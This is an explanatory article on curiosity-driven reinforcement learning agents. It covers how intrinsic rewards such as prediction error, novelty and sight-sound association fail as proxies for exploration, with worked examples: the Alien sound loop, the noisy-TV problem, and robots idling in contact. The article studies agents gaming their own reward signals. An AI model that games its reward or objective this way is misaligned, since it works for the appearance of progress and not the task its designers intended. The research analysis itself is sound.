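# How curiosity-driven agents exploit their own reward: trivial associations, repetitive cues and reward loops

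## What is a curiosity agent, and what does its reward stand for?

A curiosity agent is a program that learns by trial and error and whose reward comes, partly or wholly, from its own models of the world. It earns more when it encounters something that is new to those models, hard to predict or useful to learn from. Researchers build such agents because many tasks give so little feedback that an ordinary learning program never starts to learn. Designers can't measure useful exploration directly, so they reward a measurable stand-in, such as the size of the agent's prediction errors. Maximising this stand-in sometimes leads the agent to explore widely, but not always.

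### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning to which these agents belong, works in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (a frame of a video game, say), chooses an action (a joystick move), and then receives the next observation together with a number, the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Most practical systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, and maximise the discounted return:

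r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common setting for video games, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing.

Nobody tells the agent which actions were right. The learning algorithm compares the returns that followed different actions and makes the actions with higher returns more likely. This works well in a game that awards points every few seconds. But if a game awards no points for the first several hundred moves, nearly every attempt ends with a return of zero, and the algorithm has no basis for favoring some actions over others. Researchers call such a reward sparse. According to *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), an agent with a sparse reward has no local hint about how to improve, so it never finds the reward and never learns the task.

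The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and treasure. Its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). The simplest way to explore is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent follows its current policy but takes a random action with a small probability ε. Random actions almost never produce a safe path through a room of traps. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, report that most published agents of the time averaged close to zero points and missed most of the 24 rooms in the game's first level.

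*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives a cleaner demonstration, using a virtual maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

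### Adding a reward that the agent computes itself

The reward for reaching the goal in that maze is a task reward, also called an extrinsic reward: it measures success at the task. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own experience or models. The usual way to combine the two, which Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, write out for several methods at once, is

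r = e + β × i

where e is the task reward, i is the intrinsic reward and β is a positive number that sets how much curiosity counts. For sparse Atari games Burda and colleagues simply set β to 0.01 without tuning it. A pure curiosity agent drops e altogether, and its designers look at the game score only afterwards, to see what the agent did. Methods differ mainly in how they define i.

*Prediction error.* The agent trains a forward model, a neural network that takes the current observation and action and predicts what comes next. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the outcome:

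i = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, f is the forward model, and φ is a function that reduces the next image to a shorter list of numbers, its features. Predicting raw pixels works badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominate the error. Instead, φ can be an untrained network with random weights, or a network trained on the side task of guessing which action the agent took between two successive observations. The "inverse-dynamics" features learned from this task should favour things the agent can control.

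*Novelty.* A novelty bonus pays for rarity. In a world small enough for the agent to count its visits to each state, the bonus can be

i = 1/√n

where n is the number of visits. The first visit pays 1, the fourth pays 0.5 and the hundredth pays 0.1. The square root has a statistical basis: uncertainty about a state shrinks at the same rate as visits accumulate. In a video game the exact same screen rarely comes up twice, so plain counts say little. Bellemare and colleagues therefore train a model that assigns a probability to each screen and check how much that probability rises after one more look. A large rise means an unfamiliar screen, and the method converts it into a "pseudo-count" that takes the place of n. With this bonus their agent learned to move through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames. Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, gets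 at familiarity by another route. A fixed random network turns each observation into a list of numbers, a second network learns to copy it, and the copying error serves as the bonus, since it tends to be large on observations unlike those already seen.

*Learning progress.* This reward depends on how much the model improves, whatever the size of its remaining error. If eₙ(A) is the model's error on some event A, and eₙ₊₁(A) is its error on the same event after one more piece of experience, the reward is

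i = eₙ(A) − eₙ₊₁(A)

If an agent is rewarded for improving its predictions, its reward for watching coin tosses should in principle fall to zero, because its errors stay large but stop shrinking. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of their co-authors, who first rewarded surprise and later rewarded the reduction of error. Improvement is difficult to measure in practice because it requires comparing a model with its earlier version. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network to estimate the error the earlier version would have made.

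*Association between senses.* Dean, Tulsiani and Gupta (2020), in *See, Hear, Explore*, give up predicting the future and ask whether a sight and a sound go together. Their discriminator D, a classifier, takes an image v and a sound s and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the two belong together. The reward is

i = −log D(v, s)

The reward is 0 when the discriminator recognises a pairing with full confidence (a score of 1), about 0.7 when the score is 0.5, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

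Researchers still use these ideas. For example, the robotics paper *Learning to See through Action* (2026) computes curiosity from the errors of a vision model and a world model together.

### Two gaps between the reward and exploration

Each of these formulas is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the useful exploration the designer wants. Dean and colleagues explain that prediction error can stand in for novelty because unpredictable situations are more likely to be new. But Burda and colleagues note that a model's error can be high because it has seen few similar examples, because the outcome is random, because the model lacks information or capacity, or because training has failed to find a good fit. The error is a sensible guide to where to go next only when it comes from a shortage of examples. The agent receives a single number and cannot tell from it which cause produced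 the error.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) uses an invented machine to show how far the proxy can diverge from the goal. The machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. "Inspection" reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display switched off. "Play" keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with digits and colours according to a partly random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. Inspection is the more informative choice because an inspecting agent could use the known rule to generate typical display output for itself, whereas a playing agent cannot reconstruct what inspection would have revealed.

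The proofs show that two of the familiar rewards can favour skipping inspection. Under a count-based novelty bonus, every best policy skips inspection once the agent's score covers 64 steps or more, because the active display supplies a wider variety of observations. Under a reward for surprise, every best policy skips inspection at any discount factor below 1. Under a reward for information gain, which measures how much the agent's beliefs about the alarm change, the best policies do inspect at those same discount factors. Viteri and colleagues built the machine to separate these cases, so it cannot show how often the difference matters in practice. But the proofs concern policies that maximise the reward perfectly, so a weak learning algorithm does not explain the failure, and a better one would only find the uninformative policy sooner.

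A reward may also track exploration well at first, then stop doing so once the agent starts to maximise it. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, analyses a reward with two parts, the variety of states the agent reaches and the predictability of each outcome. When the agent estimates variety across a whole batch of experience, that part is the same for every action in the batch, so it cannot favour one action over another. Only predictability is left to improve, and the policy may settle on a few states that are easy to predict. The argument is mathematical, with no experiment to support it, but it explains why a strong correlation between reward and exploration early in training is weak evidence that the agent will still be exploring at the end.

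The other gap is that intrinsic reward changes during training. A game always awards the same points for the same feat, but an intrinsic reward comes from a model that is still learning, so the same behaviour earns less as the model improves. As Burda and colleagues put it, "what is new and novel becomes old and boring with time". Designers want this decline because it moves the agent on to the next unfamiliar place. Burda and colleagues tested for it in random network distillation, using images of handwritten digits. They trained the copying network on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

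The same paper shows the side effect on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents trained on the novelty bonus alone got their best scores when they handled objects such as keys, and in the most successful setting four out of five runs reached a best score of 6,700 points. But the agents had no incentive to repeat those actions once they became routine, so the scores did not stay high. Abandoning routine actions is correct behaviour for an explorer, but it works only if the reward declines at the right speed. That speed depends on how quickly the model learns, which may have little to do with how much of the world remains unexplored.

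### Why researchers took the idea seriously

In a large-scale 2018 study, Burda and colleagues argued that pure curiosity can produce purposeful behaviour despite these gaps. Earlier tests without any task reward had been small, whereas Burda's team ran agents with a prediction-error reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated physical tasks (a four-legged walker and a juggling paddle), a two-player version of Pong, and two versions of the maze.

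The researchers removed both the task reward and the signal that an episode has ended, because that signal can reveal information about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of +1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, losing a life is like any other event. The agents still learned to avoid it, since it sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

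The curious agents earned a higher game score than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% when they used random features. The paper's appendix gives figures of about 71% and 67% for most of training. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. In two-player Pong, where curiosity drove both players, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

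Burda and colleagues attribute much of this to game design. Designers arrange games so that players keep seeing something new as they progress, so an agent that seeks novelty tends to progress too. In Breakout, for example, each brick the ball removes leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict and so gives the agent more curiosity reward. Removing a brick also scores points.

The explanation is plausible, but if curiosity and score agree because of the way people design games, there is no reason to expect them to agree in an environment that nobody designed to be interesting. Even in the games, the agreement was incomplete. The paper reports that a curious agent sometimes does worse than random play, as in Atlantis and IceHockey. In ordinary Pong, the episodes kept getting longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces rather than points.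 When the experimenters put a television with randomly changing channels into the maze, learning slowed drastically.

Random play is also a weak baseline. A year later, Ali Taïga and colleagues compared several curiosity bonuses, each combined with the game score, using the same learning algorithm and amount of training for each. On five of six games known for hard exploration, the bonuses did about as well as the ε-greedy rule. This suggests that some of the progress researchers had credited to curiosity came from stronger learning algorithms. It does not overturn the 2018 result, which concerned agents with no access to the score.

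### Three patterns of failure

The intrinsic reward can fail as a proxy for the goal in three ways, which are given descriptive names here, not standard terms. A *vanished reward* reaches zero before the agent has done the useful exploring. A *flat reward* stays about the same whatever the agent does, so it gives the learning algorithm no direction. A *reward loop* is a behaviour that keeps earning intrinsic reward, however many times the agent repeats it, without adding to what the agent knows or how much of the environment it has covered.

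## What went wrong when agents were rewarded for new pairings of sight and sound?

In 2020 Dean and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with no reward except for unfamiliar pairings of picture and sound. The agents did well in most of the games, but in some the reward vanished, in others it stayed flat, and in one the agent found a reward loop. The reward formula was the same in every game, so the differences result from how each game uses sound. This makes the failures easier to compare than ones reported in separate papers.

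### How the discriminator learns

At every step the system records a picture and a short clip of the accompanying sound. A fixed network with random weights reduces the picture to 512 numbers. A Fourier transform, which measures how strong each pitch is, does the same for the sound. These two lists are the v and s that the discriminator D scores.

The discriminator needs examples of both matching and mismatched pairs of pictures and sounds. The agent's experience is full of matching pairs but has no mismatched ones, so Dean and colleagues make them. They cut the experience into trajectories of 128 steps. Half the time, the discriminator gets a picture with its real sound, and otherwise it gets the picture with a false sound s′, drawn at random from the same trajectory.

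The discriminator learns to tell whether a picture and a sound occurred at the same moment. The researchers use its score to measure novelty because they expect a discriminator trained on familiar pairs to misclassify unfamiliar ones as mismatched. But the training doesn't label pairs as old or new, so a pair can get a low score either because it is new or because the sound could have gone with almost any picture.

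The discriminator trains by minimising a loss, a number that grows with its mistakes. For a real pair the loss is

−log D(v, s)

and for a false pair it is

−(‖s − s′‖ / average distance) × log(1 − D(v, s′))

The fraction in the second formula is a weight, equal to the distance between the real sound and the false one divided by the average of such distances over the batch of training data. False sounds are drawn at random, so in a quiet stretch of play the false sound is often silence too. The false pair is then identical to the real one, and an unweighted loss would penalize the discriminator for classifying it as real. The weight is zero when the two sounds are identical, so these pairs don't affect the loss.

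The agent's reward is −log D(v, s), calculated only on real pairs. The researchers gave the policy only images so that they could compare it fairly with methods that use only vision. The agent therefore learns which actions tend to bring reward without access to the sounds that produce it.

### Where the reward worked

The team trained agents on 12 Atari games for 200 million frames each, with three random seeds per method, and used the game score only to judge the results. The association reward led to higher scores than future prediction (the prediction-error reward of Burda and colleagues) in 8 of the 12 games, and higher scores than a reward based on disagreement among several prediction models in 9. In Gravitar, a hard-exploration game, the agent made progress while agents trained with the rival rewards made almost none. No method made progress on the other hard-exploration games the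 team tried.

All the agents used learning settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the rival methods, which if anything put the new reward at a disadvantage. But the choice of games helped it, because Dean's team left out games without sound and games with background music, such as Road Runner and Super Mario Bros., where a discriminator would have had the most trouble.

Extra information alone doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers added the sound features to the future-prediction method, its scores did not improve significantly. They also tried adding sound to the novelty bonus from random network distillation on Gravitar, and scores did not improve significantly there either.

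Dean and colleagues also ran agents in Habitat, a simulator with photorealistic interiors. The agent moved around an apartment with 211 locations while a fixed source played the same clip, and the simulator computed how the clip would sound from each location. With the association reward, the agent covered the whole apartment about three times faster than with future prediction. It also visited rarely seen states about eight times as often as the next-best method. Random network distillation did about as well on coverage alone, and one of the paper's reviewers asked why random movement had also done so well.

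The apartment probably suits this reward because the sound changes from place to place in a regular way. Each location has a pairing to learn, and the reward there runs out once the discriminator has learned it, neither of which is guaranteed in the Atari games.

### Q*bert and Atlantis: the reward vanishes

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and every hop makes the same sound. The discriminator learned this pairing easily, and as its score for real pairs approached 1, the reward approached 0. Dean and colleagues report that the discriminator also succeeded in Atlantis, where rewards were low too.

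The researchers point out that a high score in Q*bert requires repeated visits to states whose pairings the agent already knows, and that these visits may not matter for exploration. This is a fair point, since a low score doesn't prove poor exploration. But the reward would have run out anyway, because it depends on how many of the game's pairings are still unfamiliar. A game with very few distinct sounds runs out of new pairings long before the player has seen everything in it.

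### Space Invaders and BeamRider: the reward stays flat

Space Invaders and BeamRider have background sounds that repeat at fixed intervals. The beat plays over many different images, so an image gives little indication of whether a beat should go with it. According to Dean and colleagues, the discriminator had trouble with even the basic cases in these games, and the agent had no motivation to explore further.

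The agent stops making progress in both Q*bert and Space Invaders, but the reward nearly disappears only in Q*bert. In Space Invaders the discriminator keeps failing, so the reward stays well above zero, but the agent receives it at about the same rate whether it dodges, shoots or sits in a corner.

### Alien: the reward becomes a loop

An early version of the paper described only the failures in these four games, and a reviewer asked what had happened in Alien, a maze game in which the player runs through corridors while avoiding aliens. According to a 2021 account of the work by Dean and colleagues, when the agent passes quickly from one side of the screen to the other, the game plays a sound after a slight delay, which makes the sound hard to align with the picture. The agent learned to trigger this sound early in training and did so continuously.

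The agent is rewarded for crossing the screen because the discriminator keeps failing to match the resulting sound to the picture. The reward is not for making noise or for working out that crossing causes the sound. If the discriminator had learned to match the two, crossing would earn nothing, just as hopping earns nothing in Q*bert. The agent had found a way to keep its own classifier confused, and maximising −log D favours continuing to use it.

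The final scores fit this account. In Alien, agents averaged 108 points with the association reward and 359 with future prediction. When Dean and colleagues added the two rewards together, the average rose to 593. A plausible explanation is that the future-prediction reward shrank as the crossing became visually predictable, so unfamiliar parts of the maze became more rewarding by comparison. The combined reward also beat future prediction alone in 10 of the 12 games.

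The evidence is limited because the researchers observed the trick but give no figure for how often the agent crossed the screen or how much of its reward came from crossing. The combined agent's score of 593 shows that it played better, but it may still have crossed the screen. Training an agent with that one sound muted would be a direct test. Still, the mechanism follows from the reward formula, and a short calculation shows how strong the incentive can be.

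### What an unmatched sound pays

The calculation is an idealisation and does not come from the paper. Suppose that the sound is statistically independent of the picture, that every trajectory contains the same mix of sounds, and that the discriminator has trained until its loss is as low as possible. A given picture and sound then turn up together equally often as a real pair and as a false one, so their combined contribution to the loss is proportional to

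−log D − w(s) × log(1 − D)

where w(s) is the average distance between the sound s and a randomly drawn sound, divided by the average distance between any two randomly drawn sounds. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D = 1 / (1 + w(s))

and the reward is therefore log(1 + w(s)). A sound of typical distinctiveness has w = 1, a score of 0.5 and a reward of 0.69. A rare, distinctive sound has a larger w and pays more.

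Now take a game with only two sounds, silence on 90% of steps and a beep on the other 10%. Call the distance between them 1. A silent step is on average 0.1 away from a randomly drawn sound, a beep is 0.9 away, and two randomly drawn sounds are on average 0.18 apart. Dividing gives w = 0.556 for silence and w = 5 for the beep. A silent step pays 0.44, a beep pays 1.79, and the average is 0.58 per step. The same arithmetic for other shares of beeps gives:

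| Share of steps with a beep | Reward for a silent step | Reward for a beep | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.41 | 3.93 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 1.79 | 0.58 |
| 25% | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

More training does not reduce these rewards, because the discriminator is already the best one possible. Their effect depends on whether the agent can influence the share of beeps. If the game plays the beep on its own schedule, the agent earns an average of 0.58 per step whatever it does, so its reward stays flat, as in Space Invaders. If the agent can trigger the beep, and the share of beeps is 10%, a beep earns four times as much reward as silence, so the learning algorithm reinforces whatever the agent did to cause it. The difference shrinks as beeps become more common and disappears at 50%, but by then the average reward is at its maximum.

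By contrast, a beep that always accompanies the same distinctive picture earns no reward once the discriminator has learned the pairing. A false pair can combine that picture with a beep only if the real sound was also a beep, in which case the distance between the two sounds is 0 and the pair has no weight. The best discriminator therefore gives both the beep and the silence a score of 1, and neither earns a reward. This depends on the weighting. Under an unweighted loss, with beeps on 10% of steps, each silent step would still earn a reward of 0.64 even after the discriminator had learned the pairing perfectly. One reviewer asked for an experiment on the weighting, but the paper's ablations cover other things, such as noise and the use of sound in the rival methods.

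The delayed sound in Alien is probably not fully independent of the picture, and a crossing takes several steps, so the numbers are not estimates for that game. They do show that a repeatable action can keep earning reward indefinitely, even in a game where the pairings the discriminator has learned earn almost none.

### The dispute with the reviewers

Reviewers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, saw this as a case of an old problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck in front of a television showing random images. One reviewer of the paper by Dean and colleagues wrote that researchers had known about such "couch-potato" behaviour for decades and that the repetitive background sounds were clearly a version of it. Another described ambiguous matches between sound and picture as a related weakness.

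In their reply, which NeurIPS published, Dean and her co-authors wrote: "Error as reward is not necessarily bad; the question is what error." They argued that the discriminator's task, deciding whether a picture and a sound go together, is much easier than predicting a whole future image. Their example is a button that plays one of three sounds at random. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep earning reward from the button forever, whereas a discriminator could learn that all three sounds go with it. They conceded that the method would not overcome a purely random environment.

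The button example holds only if the agent doesn't press the button too often. False sounds come from the same 128 steps as the picture, so if the agent presses the button at every step, every false pair also combines a picture of the button with one of the three sounds. Nothing then distinguishes false pairs from real ones. In the idealised calculation, with the three sounds equally likely and equally distinct, the discriminator's score is 0.5 and every press earns a reward of 0.69. A button that is harmless to an agent with varied behaviour can therefore keep rewarding an agent that presses it constantly.

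Dean's team also added random noise to the picture and sound features in three games. The noise badly hurt future prediction in Asterix and Space Invaders, but it hurt the association reward less. This is good evidence that the discriminator can find a regular pairing underneath noise, but little evidence about cases with no regular pairing. One reviewer thought ambiguous matches would have been a more important test, and also worried about lifelike settings where the source of a sound is often out of view. The team replied that context can be enough, since the sound of a microwave goes with a picture of a kitchen even when the microwave is off-screen.

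The meta-review of Dean and colleagues' paper recommended acceptance but asked for a discussion of the couch-potato issue and of environments where the method would fail. The reviewers were partly right about background sounds, which, like the random television, produce an error that never goes away. But the beat in Space Invaders doesn't draw the agent to any particular place, because the agent hears it everywhere. Alien, which the reviewers knew only as an unexplained bad result, is much more like the television because the agent controls how often the confusing event happens.

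### Predicting the sound instead

Another 2020 paper, *Noisy Agents* by Gan, Chen and colleagues, also used sound as a source of curiosity. Its agents earned reward for failing to predict what they would hear next. The agent first collects varied sounds over about 10,000 interactions, earning reward for any sound very different from those it already has. A clustering algorithm then sorts the sounds into a small number of types, such as explosions or shots. After that, a network predicts the type of the next sound from the current picture and the chosen action, and the agent earns reward when the prediction is wrong.

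Gan and colleagues tested their agents on 20 Atari games without giving them access to the score. They report significantly better results than four vision-only curiosity methods in 15 games and comparable results in the other 5. The runs were short, at 10 million steps per game. In the three games used for the comparison, predicting the type of sound worked better than predicting its detailed features.

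The agents also learned to avoid dying. The game plays the same sound at every death, the network soon predicts it well, and dying stops earning a reward. That helped here, but the same mechanism stalled the Q*bert agent, because the familiar sound in that game accompanied the action that the player needs to keep performing. The reward formula doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so whether the loss of reward helps or hurts depends on what the game's designers attached to the sound. The paper acknowledges that sound effects in Atari games often correlate with achievements.

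Background sound caused trouble again, although the paper is inconsistent about which games it affected. The main text lists Freeway and Time Pilot as failures and attributes them to background music or noise that doesn't reflect any event. The supplement lists six other games: Crazy Climber, Ms. Pac-Man, Gopher, Tutankham, Wizard of Wor and Battle Zone. It also attributes these to background sound, but its table puts only Crazy Climber and Battle Zone in that category and classes the other four by sounds tied to events or actions. It is plausible that meaningless background sound gives the agent nothing useful, and this agrees with Dean's results, but the game-by-game evidence is weak.

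Neither set of experiments shows whether predicting sounds would have prevented the loop in Alien, because Gan's 20 games include none of the five in which Dean's team reported failures. It might not have, since Gan's network also works from the current picture and action, and a sound that arrives late could be as hard to predict as it was to match.

### Silence, idle contact and favourite objects

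Later researchers tried the idea on simulated robots. A robot arm waving in empty space makes no noise and feels nothing, so a reward tied to sound or touch should draw it towards objects. But scarce sound was a bigger problem for robots than in Atari games, where something beeps every few moments, because a robot that hasn't yet learned to touch anything hears almost nothing. Dean's team had also worried that a robot with their reward might damage its sensors to create new pairings.

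*Impact Makes a Sound and Sound Makes an Impact* (Zhao, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with the original method. Silence goes with almost any picture, so swapping sounds at random produces few false pairs. An agent that never hits anything also never earns the reward that would teach it to hit things. Instead of using false pairs, the researchers train a network to predict from the picture whether a sound is present, and they reward the agent based on the network's errors. Because silence is so common, the network could do well by always predicting it, so they count each missed sound 100 times as heavily as a false alarm. They also add a reward for errors in visual prediction, so that the agent can earn rewards before its first collision.

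The task was to push cubes out of a circle on a table. During 200,000 steps of free exploration, the agent with sound completed the task by accident more often than an agent with visual curiosity alone, and it later learned the task faster. The published comparison does not show how much the heavier weight and the visual reward each contributed.

A reward based on touch led to a failure more like the one in Alien. In *Touch-based Curiosity for Sparse-Reward Tasks*, Rajeswar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from the picture what a robot's fingers should feel, and rewarded the robot when the prediction was wrong. They chose prediction over a discriminator because touch signals are sparse and they expected a discriminator to give ambiguous results. In a free-play task, the robot interacted with a cube about four times as much as a robot without any curiosity reward.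 But when the reward relied mostly on touch, the robot tended to stay in contact without doing much, which the paper describes as "inactive behavior while satisfying the objective".

To detect this, Rajeswar and colleagues measured how far the object moved as well as how much the robot touched it. They also mixed in a reward for visual prediction error, much as Dean's team had done in Alien. A large share of visual reward led to more movement and less contact, and a small share led to idle contact. Values in the middle worked best, so somebody has to find the right mixture for each task. During exploration, before the robot received any reward for opening doors, it opened a cabinet door in 67% of attempts with the mixed reward, compared with 8% with visual curiosity alone. This is firmer evidence than the Alien anecdote because the team varied the mixture and measured the behaviour they suspected.

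A more recent system still shows a mild form of the same narrowness. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) train several models to predict what the robot will feel and reward it for actions where the models' predictions disagree. In simulation, this taught a gripper to grasp objects without any task reward, while a version without the touch component rarely interacted with the object. The researchers then put four objects in the scene and calculated an "effective number" of objects from the robot's grasps, which is 1 if all grasps go to a single object and 4 if they are divided equally. Rewarding disagreement about touch alone gave a value close to 1, and adding disagreement about vision raised it to about 2.

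A robot that sticks to one object isn't necessarily in a reward loop, because it may still be learning about that object. Iten and colleagues got slightly better results with the touch-only data when they trained a policy to pick up and place a single object. But a robot that is supposed to find out what is on the table explores poorly if it uses nearly all its grasps on a quarter of the objects. Whether the robot stuck to a few objects or explored more widely depended on which senses its designers chose.

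Two other designs from 2026 reward explicit events instead of prediction errors. *ContactExplorer* (2026) argues that the error in predicting contact forces is unreliable for robot hands with many fingers, because forces change abruptly when a finger touches or slips. It instead rewards new contact patterns, meaning new combinations of fingers and regions of the object. The agent therefore can't keep earning reward from a contact just because the model keeps mispredicting its force.

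*A conceptual framework for learning to listen by reward* (2026) proposes a simpler rule for an agent that searches a room by ear. The agent earns a reward for reaching a sound source, but only once per source in each episode, and receives a small penalty for every step on which it finds nothing new. According to the paper, without the once-only rule the agent could exploit the first source it came across. Such a rule would have ended the loop in Alien after one crossing, but it requires an environment that records where the sources are and which ones the agent has found. Dean's agents had only the discriminator's score to tell a new event from an old one that the discriminator still could not match. The framework's first experiment used a single source in a simulated room, so the rule remains untested with more than one source.

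## Why do agents rewarded for prediction error get stuck on random events?

A prediction-error reward should fade as the agent's forward model learns to predict something unfamiliar, so that the agent moves on. When an outcome is random, however, the error stops shrinking before it reaches zero, because no amount of experience lets a model predict a fair coin toss. An agent that can keep tossing the coin can keep earning reward from the remaining error. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows unpredictable images.

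### What a perfect model still gets wrong

Suppose the forward model is already perfect, so that it gives every possible outcome its true probability. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues define the curiosity reward as surprisal:

i = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. An outcome that the model was certain of pays 0, an outcome with a probability of 1/2 pays 0.69, and one with a probability of 1/30 pays 3.4. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average reward is

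−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

This quantity is the entropy of the transition, the standard measure of how unpredictable it is. Entropy is zero when only one outcome is possible and positive otherwise. It doesn't depend on how many times the agent has seen the transition, so repetition doesn't lower the reward.

Burda and colleagues conclude that an agent with a perfect model will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy. A better model therefore doesn't solve the problem, and in one respect makes it worse. While the model is still learning, the agent also earns reward in unfamiliar places, which can draw it away from random events. Once the model has learned everything it can, only random events still give the agent reward.

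### A television against a corridor

An invented example shows how strong the pull can be. A television has 30 equally likely channels, and the agent holds the remote control. With a perfect model, each press pays ln 30, or 3.4. At a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button forever is worth

3.4 / (1 − 0.99) = 340

Nearby is a corridor with 20 transitions that the agent has never made. Each pays 5 the first time and nothing afterwards, so the whole corridor is worth at most

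5 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 91

Each step in the corridor gives more reward than a press of the button, but the corridor's total reward is about a quarter of the television's. The corridor would need about 114 new transitions to match the television.

The agent could also explore the corridor first and then return to the television. If the 20 steps back offer nothing new, this plan is worth 91 + 0.99⁴⁰ × 340, or about 319, so the best policy is still never to leave. If the agent can carry the television with it, it avoids the walk back and the plan is worth about 369, so the best policy is to explore the corridor first and then watch television forever. A coin toss, with an entropy of 0.69, is worth only 69 in total, so the agent would also explore the corridor before tossing the coin. It would still end up tossing the coin, because by then nothing else would give it any reward.

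In practice, most agents receive the squared distance between prediction and outcome as their reward, instead of the surprisal. The best prediction is then the average of the possible outcomes, and the remaining error is their variance. Suppose that all channels are equally likely and any two are the same distance d apart. Going from two channels to thirty raises the expected error from 0.25d² to 0.48d², which is less than double, while the surprisal rises fivefold. Doubling the distance between the channels quadruples the error. A squared-error agent is therefore drawn to events whose outcomes look very different from each other, even if there are only two possible outcomes.

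*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a test environment where this leftover error is easy to calculate. The agent moves around a 30 × 30 grid. Half the cells always look the same, and the other half show 200 new random black or white pixels on every visit. The best guess for each random pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. The distance between prediction and outcome is therefore √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the model trains.

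### The problem in 1991

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) describes a flaw in his earlier design, which rewarded a controller whenever reality differed from what its world model had predicted. He had expected the controller to get "bored" with a situation as the model improved. However, in a world with some randomness, the controller will focus on the parts that are inherently unpredictable, where it keeps receiving reward even though the model can't be expected to improve.

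Schmidhuber pointed out a related problem: some parts of the world are predictable in principle but hard to learn, and a reward based on error does not direct the agent to the easy parts first. To solve both problems, he proposed rewarding the agent for improvement in its model's predictions, an idea now called learning progress.

He tested this answer in an artificial world with 100 states, which responded partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random search. But the experiment compared his method only with random search, not with an agent rewarded for raw error, so the paper's warning is supported by argument alone.

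In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) wrote that his 1990 design had "optimistically assumed" that a predictor improves wherever its error is high. He explained that noise in the world or the predictor's computational limits may prevent this. He also named other researchers who had recently built agents that used prediction errors directly, more than ten years after the warning. One reason may be that measures of improvement tend to require a lot of computation and are therefore hard to scale, as Burda and colleagues wrote when they introduced random network distillation.

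The example of a noisy screen also predates the 2018 experiments. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent sitting in front of a screen of white noise, which is endlessly unpredictable but uninteresting. It also describes an agent that always stays in the dark, where everything it sees is perfectly predictable and equally uninteresting. Rewarding an agent for surprise leads it to stay at the screen, while rewarding it for correct predictions leads it to stay in the dark.

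### A television in the maze

In 2018 Burda's team carried out the thought experiment. They had looked for the effect in their game experiments without finding it, so they returned to the nine-room maze where curiosity had helped agents find a distant goal. They added a television and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The agent still received both the task reward and its curiosity reward.

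The television drastically slowed learning, both with random features and with inverse-dynamics features, but with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) overstated this result in *Episodic Curiosity Through Reachability* when they wrote that the agent "learns to switch channels forever". Burda and colleagues do not explain how these agents succeeded. The task reward may have become the main influence on an agent's behavior once it had reached the goal a few times by chance.

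The inverse-dynamics features did not help, even though they should leave out things that the agent can't affect, such as leaves moving in the wind. The agent can change the channel, however, and the network has to represent what is on the screen to recognise that the agent has pressed the button.

The agent controls how often the confusing event happens, as it does with the sound in Alien, so it gets a reward loop rather than a flat reward. Burda and colleagues warn that an agent that creates the randomness can reward itself without making progress.

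### Two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge

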